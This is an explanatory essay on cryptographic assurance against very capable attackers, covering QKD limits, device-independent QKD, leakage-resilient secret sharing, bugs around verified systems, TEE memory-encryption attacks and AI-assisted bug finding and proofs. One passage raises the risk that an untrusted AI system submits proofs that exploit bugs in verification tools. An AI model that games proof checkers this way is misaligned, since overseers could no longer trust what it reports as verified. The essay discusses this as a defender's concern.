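In 2024 the *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, published jointly by French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies, concluded that QKD was suitable only for niche uses. It noted that claims of "unconditional" security can never apply to actual devices, and that some commercial QKD protocols had lacked an adequate proof and turned out to be insecure. In August 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Quantum networking technologies* that it would not support QKD for government or military use.

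Both papers stress that QKD does not establish who is at the other end of the link. Alice and Bob need either a post-quantum signature scheme, which relies on a hardness assumption, or a secret key they already share. This objection is weaker than it appears, because a signature has to resist forgery only while Alice and Bob create the key. Someone who breaks the scheme ten years later cannot go back and impersonate Bob. If they use a shared key instead, a short one is enough with authentication tags like Carter and Wegman's, and QKD can then extend it into a long one.

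QKD's low speed is a bigger problem. To keep the guarantee against unlimited computing power, Alice and Bob must use their key as a one-time pad. According to the four European agencies, QKD is far too slow to supply enough key for this in most realistic applications, so users feed its keys into ciphers such as AES and again depend on a hardness assumption. An attacker can also stop the link by disturbing it constantly, because Alice and Bob must discard any key that might not be secret.

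Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study for the British government, drew on 38 interviews and found that QKD was being used only in research, testbeds and pilot projects. Supporters argued that QKD would work well with mathematical ciphers in a hybrid system because it fails in different ways. Several critics thought post-quantum ciphers would be enough.

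The supporters' argument is stronger if the attacker is a superhuman mathematician, and both agency papers came out before AI systems began finding attacks on lattice problems. But the European agencies also recommend keys shared in advance. Sending a drive full of random numbers by courier avoids the same hardness assumptions that QKD avoids, and a courier's failures are easier to understand than a detector's.

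### Device-independent designs

Physicists have also answered the detector attacks with designs that do not require trusting the detectors. Alice and Bob share pairs of entangled particles and use some of them to play the game that separated players without entanglement win at most 75 per cent of the time. A higher score shows that the particles are entangled, whoever made the equipment. The closer the score is to the quantum maximum of about 85 per cent, the less anyone else can know about the measurement results, so Alice and Bob can turn the results from the other pairs into a key.

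In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked two rubidium atoms with 11 km of optical fibre. In 624 hours they collected 1.2 million entangled pairs, with results equivalent to winning the game almost 83 per cent of the time. They estimate that the data would yield a secure key of 135,300 bits, or about 17 kilobytes. At that rate, 0.06 bits a second, generating a key for a one-megabyte photograph would take four years.

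The fibre was on spools, and all the equipment was in one laboratory. With fibre lengths up to 100 km, the entanglement was still good enough to produce a key, but only if the experiment ran long enough to make statistical uncertainty negligible. *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) describes a different design that another team built for 25 km of spooled fibre.

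A device-independent proof removes the need to trust the detector, but it still requires that the attacker cannot predict the random choices of measurement and that the results do not leak out of the room. The atoms in Lu and colleagues' experiment give off light when the equipment reads them, so the team had to keep that light out of the outgoing fibre. The results could also escape through the kinds of emissions that researchers have measured from isolated computers.

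### A little leakage from every share

Shamir's theorem covers an attacker who sees some shares completely and the others not at all. But if all the holders use the same model of computer, a side channel might reveal a little about every share. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and whether the secret stays safe depends on the kind of arithmetic the scheme uses.

A simpler scheme, which needs every share to recover the secret, shows why. Suppose ten people each hold a random four-bit number, and the numbers add up to the secret, bit by bit without carrying. Any nine complete shares reveal nothing about the secret. But the last bits of all ten shares add up to its last bit, so leaking one bit from each person reveals a quarter of the secret.

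Now suppose the shares are numbers from 0 to 10 and add up to the secret modulo 11. Each 11 subtracted from the total to get the secret switches the result between odd and even, and the attacker cannot tell from the last bits how many times this happened. Even if it knows the secret is 5 or 6, with equal odds, it can guess correctly only about 51 per cent of the time from the last bits of all ten shares.

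Shamir's scheme can fail more badly in the first kind of arithmetic, which programmers find convenient because computers store numbers in binary. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that one well-chosen bit from each share is enough to recover the entire secret, for suitable numbers of holders and thresholds. The first repair is therefore to use remainders modulo a prime.

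Benhamouda, Degwekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that this works against any one-bit leak from each share if recovering the secret requires at least 90.7 per cent of the holders. Others gradually lowered the figure to 66.8 per cent. In October 2026 Nguyen brought it just below half, and *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Sun and Wootters, 2026) did so independently. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) reached 48.9 per cent.

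A threshold of half matters because multi-party computation often uses thresholds near a half or a third of the participants. The question is still open in general for a third. Sun and Wootters report that another team has proved security for any fixed fraction, but only for most choices of the points at which the dealer evaluates the polynomial, and with restrictions on the size of the numbers.

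All these theorems apply only when the number of holders is large enough, so they give no specific guarantee for an organisation with seven. For example, if the secret needs three-quarters of n holders, Nguyen's result for longer leaks allows (log₂ n)/96 bits to leak from each, rounded down, which is zero unless there are at least 2⁹⁶ holders. Prime arithmetic can also withstand only limited leakage, because an attack by Boudgoust and Simkin recovers the secret from about log₂ k bits of each share, plus a constant, where k is the threshold.

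Other schemes are leakage-resilient by design. In one approach, each holder stores a long random string, and the dealer hides the holder's real share behind a mask computed from that string and a second random number, the seed. The dealer splits the seed among the holders. If a holder's computer leaks a few bits of the string, those bits cannot depend on the seed, which the computer doesn't have, so the mask stays almost perfectly random to the attacker. The shares are longer than Shamir's and usually harder to compute with.

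These proofs still assume that each leak depends on only one share, or on a few in the stronger versions, and that the total amount leaked is limited. Keeping the shares in different buildings helps meet the first condition, and renewing them regularly helps meet the second.

### Sixteen bugs around verified software

Proofs can also cover the program itself. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved important parts of them correct. All three keep data consistent across several computers, which is notoriously difficult to program. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

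| Where the bugs were | Number | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The surroundings behave as the proof assumes |
| Specifications | 3 | The proved property is the one people want |
| Verification tools | 2 | The tools accept only valid proofs |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked. The connecting code was a small part of each system, so they knew where to look, and they built a testing tool that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

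An attacker with superhuman skill at finding bugs would presumably look in the same places. The two bugs in the tools are the most worrying for anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted AI system, because they could let an incorrect program pass. Checking each proof with two short checkers written by different people would make this much less likely.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Some Intel and AMD processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs a statement of what it is running, so a remote customer can check that it is the right program. A company could use this to run an AI model in someone else's data centre without revealing the weights.

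In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this protection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each needed physical access to the computer and equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. Two of the attacks extracted keys that sign the statements, which would let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

The attacks worked without breaking AES, the cipher that encrypts the memory. The processor encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so anyone watching the memory could recognise repetition. The encryption should have varied each time, just as the Soviet pads should have been used only once.

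Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their threat model. This is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and worries mainly about its software, but it doesn't help a customer who doesn't know where the machine is, and the signed statement doesn't include its location. It helps even less if several governments share control of AI chips, because the attackers could then include the chips' owners.

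This flaw can be repaired with counters, which Intel used in its earlier version for personal computers. They made the same data look different each time it was encrypted and let the processor detect when someone put old data back. But that version protected only about a hundred megabytes of memory. Intel left the counters out when it extended the protection to servers, because they would have slowed down machines with far more memory. Until manufacturers restore something like them, users need to keep their servers in locked, guarded rooms.

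### AI systems that find bugs and write proofs

Mistakes in ordinary cryptographic software are much more common than failures of the mathematics. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption, before it found its mathematical attacks. In January 2026 OpenSSL, one of the most widely used such libraries, fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company Aisle had found with an AI system.

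Each bug that defenders find and fix is one fewer for an attacker to use. But they have to fix it on every affected machine, because an attacker needs only one that nobody has updated. Anthropic says that models now discover so many bugs that people struggle to confirm and repair them all.

A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes. It can show, for example, that a program computes exactly the intended cipher for every possible input, or that it never reads memory it shouldn't. Chrome and Firefox already contain some cryptographic code with proofs of this kind. Proving the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of code correct took about 20 person-years.

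AI systems can now do much of this work, and the defender has to trust only the proof checker. This is one of the few areas where more capable AI clearly helps the defender. Proofs could also cover the connecting code, which contained 11 of the 16 bugs and which people had often left out because proving it correct was tedious.

Even when a system has been verified, people must still read its specification. If the specification omits timing, a verified cipher may leak its key through how long it takes to run. Proofs about software also assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes.

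### Are simpler mechanisms safer?

The NCSC advises designers to minimise unnecessary complexity, and argues that this is much harder when a system mixes quantum and classical parts. The risk of a fatal flaw grows with the number of components. If each component has a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, and flaws are independent, a system of 10 components has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a system of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance. Simplicity should matter even more against an attacker who finds nearly every flaw, because defenders can rely less on flaws staying hidden.

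However, a mechanism can look simple because it leaves the hard work to somebody else. Adding a one-time pad to a message is about as simple as encryption gets, but the Soviets failed at the harder task of producing enough pad pages without repeats, which is why VENONA succeeded. Similarly, Intel's server memory encryption was simpler than the earlier design because it left out the counters that would have hidden repetition.

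Designers should compare whole systems, including the people who make and deliver the keys, and ask what each simplification removes. Removing a network connection or an unused feature closes a way in, but removing a check usually weakens the system. For a bank with two offices, having two couriers deliver a drive of random numbers together probably leaves fewer points of failure than a quantum link. Couriers would not work for a million customers who have never met the bank's staff, so the bank would have to accept more complicated mechanisms and their flaws.
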